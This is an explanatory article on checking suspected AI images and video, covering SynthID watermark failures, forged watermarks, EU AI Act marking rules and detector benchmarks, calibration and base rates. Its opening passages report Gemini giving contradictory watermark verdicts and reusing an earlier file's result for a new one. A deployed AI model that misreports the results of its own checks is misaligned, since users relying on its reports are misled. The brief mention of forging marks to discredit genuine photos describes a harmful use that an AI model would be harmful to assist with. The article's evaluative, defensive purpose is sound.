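The contradiction between the two answers that cited SynthID is harder to explain. The Intercept could not tell whether the system had first detected a mark that wasn't there or later missed a real one. But a trained decoder normally gives the same file the same score each time. Unless Google changed something that day, the error more likely came from Gemini, which may have misreported a score or written its answer without one. Google told the reporters it was trying to understand the discrepancy but never explained it.

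The Intercept had better evidence that the picture was doctored, from Noem's version and a lawyer who had been at the arrest, but it could no longer support the claim about whose AI was responsible. The reporters also hadn't saved the wording of their prompt, which Google kept asking for. Anyone who checks a picture through a chatbot should keep the prompt, the exact file and the full answer.

The cause is much less doubtful in the second case. *Warning*, an article by Schenk for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, reports a test he ran after Gemini contradicted itself about a video. He had Gemini generate a picture of a confused robot, used a phone to photograph a confused colleague, and made a short video of each. In each of four separate chats, he uploaded one file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, and then did the same with a second file. Two chats began with the real file and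 two with the AI file.

In all four, Gemini repeated its conclusion about the first file when he asked about the second. It wrongly reported a watermark in a real photo that followed an AI picture, and missed the watermark in an AI picture that followed a real photo. The type of file made no difference, since an unmarked image could also make Gemini miss the watermark in a later video. His colleagues reproduced the fault with other material.

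The watermark test itself probably worked, but Gemini attached an old result to a new file when it replied. Until Google fixed the bug, users could avoid it by starting a new chat for each file. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that the fix had gone out worldwide, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm it. The bug does not obviously explain The Intercept's case, in which Gemini gave different answers about the same picture.

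Full Fact (2026) published the third case on 21 October, two weeks after the SynthID Detector opened to the public. The tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, but the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

The SynthID Detector is a standalone site, so a chatbot mixing up its files is not a plausible cause. Either the decoder flagged pictures that never carried a mark, or the pictures were marked because someone had used an AI tool for a small correction before the politician posted them. A public tool that handles enough photographs is bound to make the first kind of mistake occasionally. A denial doesn't rule out the second explanation, since politicians often don't know what an aide or an app did to a photo. Google's decision to update the tool suggests that it saw something to improve, but that could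 have been the test or the wording.

Even with a perfect decoder, the wording "made or edited" would be a problem because it covers both an invented crowd and a real crowd under a brightened sky. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* reports that Google told the organisation a watermark can't show which of these happened. A literally correct label can therefore lead readers to think that a real event was fabricated.

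### Light edits by phones and apps

Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* shows how easily this could happen. John Swinney, the leader of the Scottish National Party, shared a photo of a press event in Edinburgh in which the writing on some signs was garbled. Agency photos of the same event show clear writing and a darker billboard. The party did not directly say whether it had used AI, but a spokesperson said that someone had quickly enhanced the billboard because bright sunlight had obscured it, and that the people in the picture were "100% real". The agency photos support the claim that the event took place, even though the signs in Swinney's photo are flawed.

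Phones now let anyone who takes a photo, including an eyewitness, edit it with generative AI. A resident who tidies up a dark picture of an explosion before sending it may add an AI mark to real evidence without knowing that such marks exist. If 2% of the genuine pictures that reach a desk carry a mark from a harmless edit, then a detected mark in the invented example above is only about 20 times as probable for a fake as for a genuine picture, down from 400 times.

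Conversely, Google's system may leave no detectable mark on a very small edit, so someone could use AI to add a missile streak to a photo of a real sky and the check would find no watermark. An editor can therefore learn little about whether an edit matters from how much of the picture AI made.

The SynthID Detector can help a little, because it highlights the parts of an image or video where it finds the mark. An editor would have different questions about a mark found only in the sky above the silos than about one that covers the whole frame. Some phones also record how a photo was made and edited. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* notes that Pixel 10 photos include Content Credentials, which give details of edits and whether generative AI was used. If that record is lost before the photo reaches the editor, the editor can ask the witness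 which app he used and compare the picture with the unedited file, if the witness still has it.

### Forged marks

A watermark is useful mainly because it is unlikely to be present unless AI generated the media, and forgery undermines that inference. *Reject and Report* (2026) warns that someone who can put a valid watermark on an authentic photograph can make it appear AI-generated. A government could use this to discredit a real picture of an atrocity.

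Published success rates for forging some academic watermarks are very high. *PP-Mark* (2026) tested two, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, with each detector set to flag 1% of unmarked images. Tree-Ring's detector accepted 95.3% of the forged marks on average, and Gaussian Shading's accepted all of them. These rates can't be used as estimates for SynthID, because both schemes build the mark in while the image is being generated, whereas SynthID adds it afterwards.

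Gowal and colleagues treat forgery as a threat that Google has to defend against. One defence they describe requires an image both to carry the right mark and to resemble an entry in a database of images that Google's tools have generated. A real photograph with a forged mark would fail the second test. They present this as an option and do not claim that the public detector works this way. For now, an editor should not reject a picture over a watermark alone if it has a witness who answers questions, an unedited original and other footage from the same street.

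### What EU law now requires

The Next Web's article on the McConnell image, *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, gave voluntary adoption as a central limit of watermarking. In the European Union, however, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, audio, images and video in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect them as artificially generated or manipulated. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, although generators already on sale by then may have had longer to comply, because the European Commission had proposed a transition period for them.

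The article is narrower than the EBU's description of it as a requirement to label all AI-generated or modified content. Providers need not mark output if their system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user put in. This exception could well cover a brightened billboard but should not cover an added missile. The Act also doesn't prescribe a marking technique, so a company might comply with a mark that the SynthID Detector can't read.

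Article 50 separately requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines deepfakes as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Its definition of such users excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a private person who posts a deepfake of a missile strike for fun may not have to disclose anything. A professional propagandist inside the EU would have to, but is unlikely to comply, and can also run an open model on his own computer and switch the marking off.

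## Detectors that look for traces of AI generation

A newsroom can use forensic detectors to test a picture for traces of AI generation even if a propagandist has switched off the generator's watermark and the file carries no signed record. These detectors need no help from the company behind the generator. Journalists can also look for traces by eye, but Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* explains that clues such as odd hands or unnatural blinking soon go out of date, so demand for automated detectors is growing.

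### How a detector learns to score a picture

Researchers understand some of the traces. Many generators enlarge an image in steps as they produce it, which leaves faint repeating patterns. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a standard method to bring out such patterns. They subtracted a denoised copy of each picture from the original and measured how strongly each repeating pattern occurred in the fine noise that remained. Fakes from social media had quite different patterns from fakes made in laboratories.

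Developers usually train a detector on files labelled real or fake and let it find whatever separates the two, rather than programming such patterns into it. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, built fairly simple detectors this way from networks that other researchers had already trained on ordinary pictures. Such a network turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called features, that describe what is in it. They added one final layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score.

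They then ran about 1,000 labelled pictures through the network repeatedly, and each time the software adjusted the weights slightly so that fakes would score higher and real pictures lower. They used another 116 pictures to decide when to stop training and kept 789 for the final test. Adjusting only the last layer gave worse results, so they let the training change the whole network, which has about 88 million weights in the two best versions. Nobody can tell from the weights what the detector has learned to react to. Castaneda and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that influenced each verdict, and found that their three networks relied on different parts of a picture even when they agreed.

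The user of a detector compares a new file's score with a threshold, typically 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many detectors can't process a whole video, so the user has to combine the scores of single frames. Lin and colleagues took ten frames from each video, and if any scored above 0.5, they averaged only the scores above 0.5. This rule could catch a fake that was detectable in only one frame, but it also flags a genuine video if any of the ten frames scores too high, for example because it is blurred.

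The main danger in training is that a detector can learn any difference between the real and fake pictures, even one unrelated to AI generation. If the real pictures are compressed phone photos and the fakes come straight from a generator, the easiest difference to learn is compression. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 36 detectors, cites earlier research in which this kind of shortcut explained an apparently high accuracy. Such a detector does very well on the developer's own test files, where the real and fake pictures differ in the same way, but fails on a newsroom's files.

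### New generators, damaged files and partial edits

A detector trained to recognise the traces of one generator may miss fakes made by another. "The detectors become out of date if they haven't seen new data types", the computer scientist Siwei Lyu told the Columbia Journalism Review. Lin and colleagues tested three detectors from a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. One, trained on images from an early generator called ProGAN, missed 82% of the fake political images in the test and 97% of the fake videos. Another missed 99% of the fake images and every fake video.

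Compression makes detection harder because it discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and many of the traces are in that detail. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) built a collection of over 500,000 deepfake images and found that ordinary JPEG compression or image enhancement could significantly reduce detectors' performance.

Lin and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They compressed, blurred, rotated and recoloured their files, and most detectors did about as well as before. They attribute this to the files having come from social media, where platforms had already compressed them, leaving little for further changes to remove. If that is right, the two results agree, and an editor has another reason to ask a witness for the original file.

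Real photos edited with AI are difficult for a different reason. Most detectors give one score for the whole picture, so if a fake missile streak takes up 1% of an otherwise genuine photo of the port, the other 99% pulls the score towards "real". Deshmukh and colleagues found that small AI edits made on Samsung phones were the hardest to detect of their eight kinds of fake. A filter that smooths noise across the whole frame can push the score towards "fake", since it may leave AI traces everywhere without changing anything the caption depends on.

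### Deepfake-Eval-2024

Until recently, researchers mostly tested detectors on fakes they had made themselves. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses material that people suspected of being fake in 2024. Much of it came from TrueMedia.org, a free detection site that journalists and fact-checkers used from April that year and the public from September. The rest came from posts on X that users flagged. The dataset contains 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio from 88 websites. It covers 52 languages, but 79% of it is in English.

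People tend to submit what they can't judge for themselves, so the files are harder to classify than the usual test material. Seven labellers looked for the original source of each file, checked what fact-checkers had written and searched for visible signs of AI. They left out files they couldn't decide on and counted real pictures with misleading captions as real. Chandra and colleagues also removed files without a lifelike human face.

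The main measure of detector performance was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine file. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table compares the results of six free detectors on the tests from their original publications and on the new files.

| Detector | Medium | AUC on original tests | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
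| UFD | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Images | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 |

Chandra and colleagues report relative drops in AUC of 45% for images and 50% for video. The average for images fell from 0.97 to 0.54, which is a drop of about 45%. The same calculation for video gives only 41%, so the published 50% doesn't match the table. Relative drops in AUC are also misleading, because a useless detector still scores 0.5. The detectors lost roughly nine tenths of their advantage over guessing on both images and video.

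UFD flagged 99% of the genuine images as fake, while NPR missed 71% of the fake ones. The video detectors did worse on clips apparently made by a newer type of generator. Their accuracy was 31% lower on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, and 17% lower on videos in which something other than a face had been altered, such as an object or location. Retraining on part of the collection improved the video detectors overall, but it did not solve the problem with non-face alterations, which is the one most relevant to pictures of explosions.

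The file's origin and quality may also matter, but there is less evidence on that. Chandra and colleagues found that image detectors they had retrained were 9% less accurate on pictures that contain text, as many screenshots do. They found no significant difference by the subject's skin colour, but this is weak reassurance, since detectors that are close to guessing overall can't do much worse for one group. They report an effect of language only for audio.

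Commercial tools did considerably better. Chandra and colleagues tested the December 2024 versions of eight image tools and six video tools, which their contracts barred them from naming. The image tool with the highest AUC, 0.90, was 82% accurate. It was nearly always right when it flagged a picture as fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. A fuller table in the supplement lists another image tool with 86% accuracy and a slightly lower AUC. The best video tool was 78% accurate, and the next two were 66% and 59% accurate.

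According to Chandra and colleagues, all of these fall short of human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they estimate to be at least 90%. They inferred that figure from agreement between labellers instead of measuring it directly. The lead labeller reviewed a tenth of the files a second time and disagreed with the first label for 9% of the images and 6.6% of the videos. But matching labels can both be wrong. The labellers could also search for the original and read fact-checks, while the detectors had only the file. It is reasonable to conclude that a person with a search engine beats a detector, but the test doesn't show that an analyst with only the file would.

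Free detectors have since caught up with commercial ones on the images. Castaneda and colleagues raised the accuracy of the approach behind UFD from 63% to 81%, mostly by training it more carefully. For one network, making the weight adjustments a hundred times smaller increased accuracy on the 116 validation pictures from 61% to 84%. Answering "fake" every time would have scored 61% on the final test, so the improvement is real but smaller than it sounds. They had also trained on pictures from the same collection as the test pictures, an advantage the commercial tools didn't have. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an accuracy of 85.8% and an AUC of 0.915 for a newer system, about level with the best commercial tool in the original study. All of these results are for fakes that circulated in 2024.

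### Political fakes

Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which collects manipulated or disputed political media that people have shared, mostly in English and about the United States. The files date from 2018 to September 2025. Ten hired labellers judged each file by eye, and specialists then rechecked the doubtful ones against fact-checks and other evidence.

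Twelve academic detectors reached an AUC of at most 0.75 on images and 0.74 on video. They were trained mostly on faces, so they may well have missed manipulation elsewhere in a picture. Of nine commercial image tools, Reality Defender did best, with an accuracy of 93.5% and an AUC of 0.96. Four of the tools in the study had an accuracy below 65%, although several companies advertised more than 98 or 99%.

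Most of the files were fake, which inflates the accuracy figures. Answering "fake" every time would have been correct for about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Only four of the nine commercial image tools beat that, and none of the three video tools did. Incode, which companies use for identity checks, correctly classified 91% of the images it accepted. Lin and colleagues praise it as well calibrated, but its AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Its accuracy therefore probably reflects how few real images there were rather than any ability to recognise them.

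On video, Hive had the highest AUC of the commercial tools (0.78) but the lowest accuracy (45%), because it missed 66% of the fakes. (The paper's discussion at one point treats these misses as real videos wrongly flagged, but the arithmetic works only if they are fakes.) Its scores separated fakes from real videos to some extent, so a lower threshold would have caught more fakes. An ordinary user can't tell that a lower threshold would help without a set of videos already known to be real or fake.

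The study provides little evidence about false positives because it tested so few real images, 18 according to its text or 32 judging by its tables. Its results for commercial detectors also date from September 2025, and companies update these tools often.

### Crisis videos from current generators

The most relevant test for a clip like the one of the port is in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026). Liang and colleagues started with 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, accidents and other public events. They gave the first frame of each clip, with a written description, to nine video generators, including Seedance 2.0, Kling and Runway, which produced 16,056 fake continuations. A hoaxer could use the same method to turn a single real photo of the port into a video of it exploding. Liang and colleagues saved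 all the clips, real and fake, in the same format and without sound, so that a detector couldn't use format or sound to tell them apart.

Seven conventional detectors had AUCs ranging from 0.68 to 0.99 on earlier tests. On the new clips, their average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. In 26 of the 63 pairings of a detector with a generator, the AUC was below 0.5, meaning that the fakes tended to get lower scores than the real clips. With thresholds that flagged 5% of the real clips, the detectors caught on average between 3% and 8% of the fakes, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught.

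A newsroom also could not have chosen the right detector from published rankings. Two detectors each came first on four generators, and a third came first on Kling. One detector that had ranked second of six on an earlier test fell to sixth.

Liang and colleagues also tested two newer detectors, both language models that can process video and were trained to recognise AI clips. These caught 46% of the fakes on average, but 1.4% after the videos went through simulated social media sharing. They also did worse the more real material the generator had to work with, catching 71% of the fakes made from only a written description and 28% of those made with a real first and last frame.

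Human reviewers weren't much better. They recognised 69% of the clips from open-source generators as fake, but only 53% of those from commercial generators and 41% of those from Seedance 2.0. The seven conventional detectors did slightly worse than guessing on the 633 fakes that all five reviewers judged to be real.

The study did not include commercial detectors, which did better than free ones in both earlier comparisons and may also do better on these generators. Until somebody tests that, a desk has little reason to believe a "no AI detected" verdict on a crisis video, particularly one that has passed through several apps.

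### Real photos from the Iran war

*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes a test of detectors for both false positives and false negatives. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran the test in late April and early May. It took 15 authentic pictures related to the Iran war from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press, The New York Times and Google Earth, and made two edited versions of each with ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok.

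For the light edit, NewsGuard asked the AI tool to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary parts of the background. For the heavy edit, it asked for a change to the picture's meaning, such as a missile hitting a ship or smoke rising from a nuclear site. NewsGuard cropped Gemini's pictures to remove the watermark. It then ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of five detectors and counted a score of 50% or more as "AI-generated".

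| Tool | Real photos flagged | Lightly edited photos flagged | Heavily altered photos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

(The article gives Hive's result for heavily altered photos as both nine and 73.33%, which would be 11.)

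The tools flagged real photos as AI-generated or altered in 10 of 75 tests (13.3%), and ScamAI flagged 40% of the real photos. Hive and Sightengine flagged none, but they missed more of the heavily altered photos than the other tools did. Sightengine missed 10 of the 15 photos whose meaning had been changed. AI or Not had the best overall result, with one false positive and no misses among the heavily altered photos. But it also flagged 13 of the 15 lightly edited photos, so it was not much use for distinguishing minor edits, such as a retouched sky, from edits that change a photo's meaning, such as an added missile.

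ScamAI flagged more of the lightly edited photos than of the heavily altered ones. Its co-founder, Dennis Ng, told NewsGuard that the tool will classify a real image as AI-manipulated if it detects any AI filter, since even small enhancements leave traces. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said that its basic model is meant to flag only images that are fully AI-generated or heavily edited, and that the company has more advanced models for lighter edits. Both designs are defensible, but the same verdict can mean different things depending on the tool, and NewsGuard found that the tools don't show how much editing triggers a verdict. On 35 of the 45 images, at least one tool gave a different verdict from the others.

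The companies mostly blamed the false positives on the images. Ng said that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image, and that ScamAI could adjust its models for particular uses. AI or Not's chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, also pointed to low image quality. His company advertises 98.9% accuracy, based on its own evaluation using an academic dataset. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, said that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can all get real images flagged, and that news photos from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. He advised journalists to combine detectors with reverse image searches, metadata and checks on the source. Hive didn't reply to NewsGuard, which had also asked about a genuine video of Netanyahu in a café that Hive had flagged, apparently because of a filter or light edit.

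Baroud's answer points to a problem for anyone who checks eyewitness media, because smoke, night-time flashes, camera shake and compression by messaging apps are normal in real pictures of an attack. NewsGuard's photos came from professional agencies and newspapers, so pictures from bystanders' phones could well produce more false positives.

Fifteen photos are too few to estimate error rates precisely. A tool that wrongly flags 18% of real photos would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 15. But Deshmukh and colleagues published similar results for Hive and Sightengine in July. They tested 79 fakes and 21 real photos, choosing difficult cases, and most of the images were small and heavily compressed. Neither tool flagged a real photo, but Hive caught only 30% of the fakes and Sightengine 25%.

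Hive caught 30% of the fakes in that test. Its AUC was 0.90, so it usually scored fakes higher than real photos, but its threshold was too high for these images. It had caught about 81% of the fake images in the political database. The drop probably comes mainly from the difference in images, although Hive may also have changed its model between the two tests.

Neural Defend, the best tool in the July test, caught 99% of the fakes but wrongly flagged about one real photo in seven. One free detector had an accuracy of 81% and caught all 79 fakes, but it also wrongly flagged 19 of the 21 real photos. *Do tools that claim to detect AI fakes work?* (Thompson, 2026) describes more than 1,000 tests by The New York Times. According to *These tools can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, the Oman Observer's version of the article, many detectors did well on some AI content but weren't accurate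 enough for users to have complete confidence in them.

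## What a detector's score tells an editor: calibration, base rates and combined tools

Hive gave the genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a café a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues describe how people on X shared that figure as proof that he was dead or maimed.

An editor can read "97% likely AI" as a 97% chance that the file is fake only if someone has tested the tool and found that 97% of files with that score are fake. The result depends on which files they use. Even if the score is accurate in this sense, the tool should be wrong about three times in a hundred, so one wrong answer doesn't discredit the score.

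### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a tool's stated confidence and how often it is right at that confidence. To measure it, researchers run the tool on files whose origin they know, group the files by score, and count the fakes in each group. Here is an invented detector with 200 files:

| Score shown | Files | Actually fake | Share that is fake | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 10 points |
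| 50% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 10 points |
| 97% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 27 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its number of files. Here it is (100 × 10 + 40 × 10 + 60 × 27) ÷ 200, or about 15 points, which researchers write as 0.15. The average doesn't show the larger gap in the row an editor cares about most, where 18 of the 60 files that scored 97% were genuine.

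AUC can't reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a company halved every score its tool gave, the AUC would stay the same but the percentages would mean something else. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, BitMind's test of its own detector, reports an AUC of 0.999 on recompressed images from Facebook. The detector ranked nearly every fake above nearly every real picture, but its calibration error was 0.134.

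Good calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. If 5% of the files a news desk receives are fake, a program that gave every file a 5% chance of being fake would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help an editor tell the fake files from the real ones.

### Calibration on unfamiliar files

BitMind's detector had a calibration error of about 0.03 on three standard image collections. On a collection of 1.4 million images, most of them fake and many compressed or shrunk, the error was 0.479 and the detector was badly overconfident.

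Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, looked for what drives such failures by testing three face-swap detectors, each on fakes from about 20 generators, for 61 pairings in all. The calibration error ranged from 0.02 to 0.58 and rose as the AUC fell, with correlations between −0.95 and −0.98. The detectors were most overconfident about the generators they recognised worst.

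Developers can correct scores with a calibrator, a formula that converts each raw score into the share of fakes found at that score among files known to be real or fake. In Biswas's tests, about 100 labelled frames from a generator were enough to reduce the typical error to between 0.03 and 0.05, even for a detector that tended to rank real frames above fake ones. But he also fitted a calibrator once, on familiar generators, and applied it unchanged to the rest, as a company would have to. The error then averaged 0.033 where the AUC was above 0.85 and 0.451 where the AUC was below 0.60. A newsroom with a suspicious clip usually has to rely on this kind of reused calibrator, since it can't collect 100 labelled frames from a generator it hasn't identified. Biswas used only pictures of faces, so I would not apply his exact figures to explosions, though the pattern is likely to hold.

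Ordinary re-encoding can have the same effect as an unfamiliar generator. *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, a 2026 paper, describes a detector that flagged none of 15 real frames as fake when given the files their host had published. When the researchers re-encoded files with their own software, the detector labelled every one fake, including real photographs.

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) uses the material closest to eyewitness video. Participants filmed themselves at home doing everyday things, and the researchers made face-swapped versions. On these 1,000 videos, 95 detectors were right 54% of the time on average. Their confidence averaged 81.5% when they were right and 79.8% when they were wrong, so a high-confidence answer was hardly more reliable than a low-confidence one. Among the 100 people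 who judged the same collection, confidence averaged 90.1% when they were right and 76.7% when they were wrong.

### What a flag means at different base rates

Even with reliable error rates for its detector, a newsroom can't tell how likely a flagged file is to be fake without knowing the base rate of fakes. The table shows what happens to 1,000 files at two desks if the detector catches 80% of fakes, an assumed figure, and flags 13.3% of genuine files, the pooled rate in NewsGuard's audit.

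| | 5% of files are fake | Half of files are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 40 | 400 |
| Fakes missed | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine files flagged | 127 | 67 |
| Chance that a flagged file is fake | 24% | 86% |
| Chance that an unflagged file is fake | 1% | 19% |

At the first desk, the detector flags 167 files, of which only 40 are fake. It performs no worse there than at the second desk, but it checks 950 genuine files instead of 500, so it wrongly flags more of them.

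This calculation is Bayes' rule. The chance that a flagged file is fake equals the base rate times the detection rate, divided by the share of all files flagged. Better detectors have the same problem when fakes are rarer. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of fakes and flags 1% of genuine files. If 1% of the files are fake, only about 48% of its flags are correct.

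The right base rate is the share of fakes among the files a desk checks, which may differ from the share across the internet. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggests that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake in realistic collections, so most of the videos flagged by even an extremely accurate model would be real. But people rarely dispute holiday videos, and *Deepfake Detection* (2022) points out that the files whose authenticity comes into question are not a sample of everything online. A desk can estimate its own rate by logging how many of the last few hundred files it checked turned out to be fake. The editor can then adjust that rate for the source of each new file.

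Published test scores also depend on base rates. In *MERIT*, Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of a system that checks pictures together with their headlines, on a collection where about 70% of the items were misinformation. They used F1, a common summary score that gives no credit for passing genuine items. The version with the highest F1 flagged 97% of the genuine items as misinformation.

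### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the file is fake than if it is genuine. It separates what the tool contributes from what the editor already knew. For a flag from the detector above, the ratio is 80 ÷ 13.3, or 6.

To use it, the editor starts with the odds that a file is fake. At the first desk there are 50 fakes to 950 genuine files, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 19, which is 6 chances in 25, or 24%, that the file is fake.

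The same method applies to a score of 97% from a perfectly calibrated tool. Suppose the company calibrated it on a collection that was half fake. In that collection, the odds that a file with this score is fake are 97 to 3, so the likelihood ratio is about 32. At a desk where 5% of files are fake, a file with the same score has a 63% chance of being fake.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, provide error rates from which anyone can work out likelihood ratios. They tested 24 tools on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for claims about public events, and on 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. These are four of the tools, with the last three columns calculated from their results:

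| Tool | Fakes caught | Genuine photos flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance of a fake if 5% are fake | Chance of a fake if half are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 38 | 67% | 97% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 12 | 38% | 92% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% | 1.3 | 7% | 57% |
| PGC | 15.5% | 14.6% | 1.1 | 5% | 52% |

FakeVLM caught more fakes than any other tool in the test, but it also flagged half the genuine photos, so its flag is almost no evidence that a photo is fake. Gemini's flag is strong evidence, but its "real" verdict is not strong evidence that a photo is genuine, because it missed 40% of the fakes. If an editor thought a picture was as likely to be fake as real, a "real" verdict from Gemini should lower her estimate of the chance that it's fake only to about 29%.

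Many forensic scientists report likelihood ratios for this reason. The scientist says how strongly the evidence supports one account over another, and the court supplies the starting odds. A newsroom could split the work between tool and editor in the same way, but detectors generally show a percentage but not the assumed base rate.

*ASVspoof 5* (2024), a competition for detectors of synthetic speech, for the first time encouraged entrants to submit scores that work as likelihood ratios (in logarithmic form), though it didn't require them. It measures the quality of these scores with a penalty, which is 0 for perfect scores and 1 for a tool that always gives a likelihood ratio of 1 and so provides no information. *WeDefense* (2026) reports a detector with a penalty of 5.9 on the competition's evaluation recordings, much worse than providing no information. A correction fitted on the development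 recordings cut the penalty to 0.54 on those recordings, but only to 0.91 on the evaluation recordings.

### Why a second detector may add little

An editor whose detector flags a file will often try a second one. If the second detector has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the likelihood ratios multiply, so two flags have a combined ratio of 6 × 6 = 36. At the desk where 5% of files are fake, 32 of the 50 fakes and about 17 of the 950 genuine files get flagged by both tools, so a file with two flags has about a 65% chance of being fake.

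If the two tools always make the same mistakes, the second flags the same 40 fakes and 127 genuine files as the first. The probability that a flagged file is fake stays at 24%, although the editor now feels surer. Most real pairs are in between. If the second tool repeated half of the first one's false positives and confirmed 36 of its 40 correct flags, the probability would be about 36%.

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that detectors often miss the same fakes. On 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the 24 tools returned "real". If each tool had kept its own miss rate but the tools' errors had been independent, this would have happened on only about 12% of the images.

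Detectors often learn from the same public collections and build on the same pretrained networks, so they pick up the same traces and shortcuts. If two of them have learned to associate heavy compression with AI, both will flag the same real video after a messaging app has compressed it. The 95 detectors in Postiglione and colleagues' study were 32 designs trained on three collections. Combining them raised accuracy from 61% to 87% on a standard set of YouTube-sourced videos, but only from 54% to 61% on the home videos, which were less like the training material.

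Running one detector on several copies of a picture doesn't provide independent evidence. In *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 10,000 online copies of 162 pictures and found that a detector's score can change a good deal as copies lose quality. Their method adds up the evidence from all the copies but gives damaged ones less weight, which improved balanced accuracy by about 8% on average compared with averaging the scores. The researchers acknowledge that adding the evidence assumes the copies are independent, which they are not.

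Human judgement seems a better complement. Postiglione and colleagues found no video on which the combined human verdict and the combined AI verdict were both badly wrong. This is limited evidence that their errors are independent, because on the home videos people were badly wrong only eight times and the detectors seven, and so few errors would rarely coincide by chance. The two groups also made different kinds of error, as all eight human errors were missed fakes and all seven AI errors were false positives. Even so, adding the detectors to the human verdict didn't improve accuracy on the home videos, which was 92.8% without them and 92.4% with them.

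An editor will usually learn more from a check that doesn't depend on the pixels, such as finding an earlier copy of the picture or calling the witness, than from a second detector. Compression can mislead both detectors in the same way, but it doesn't affect whether the witness knows details of the scene, such as which floor a balcony is on.

### What a small test can show

These calculations all depend on error rates, and many published rates come from tests on very few files. A detector that makes no mistakes on so few files could still have a high error rate.

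If a tool wrongly flags a share *p* of genuine files, the chance that it makes no mistakes on *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of no mistakes is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, or nearly 20% for the 15 real photos that Hive and Sightengine passed. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a newsroom therefore needs to test about 300 genuine files if none is flagged, or about 475 if one is.

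The 13.3% is uncertain as well. It comes from only 75 tests, so with sampling error the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 23%. At the desk where 5% of files are fake, the chance that a flagged file is fake could then be anywhere from 15% to 39%, rather than 24%. Even this range is too narrow, because the 75 tests used the same 15 photos five times. The 13.3% also averages tools with very different results, so an editor should use the rate for her own tool instead.

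Larger tests reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. Gemini's false-positive rate of 1.6% in Yu and colleagues' test comes from 10 photos out of 638, so its likelihood ratio of 38 could plausibly be from about 20 to 80. A test on 300 agency photos would also be weak evidence of how a detector performs on files from bystanders. A newsroom would do better to test it on genuine phone pictures from its own archive, with the same compression they had on arrival.

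### Thresholds and undecided files

How sure an editor needs to be depends on what she plans to do. Suppose she considers running a fake nine times as bad as dropping a genuine file, and counts the harm of dropping a genuine file as 1. If the chance that the file is fake is *p*, the average harm is 9 × *p* if she runs it and 1 − *p* if she drops it, so dropping it is better when *p* is above 10%.

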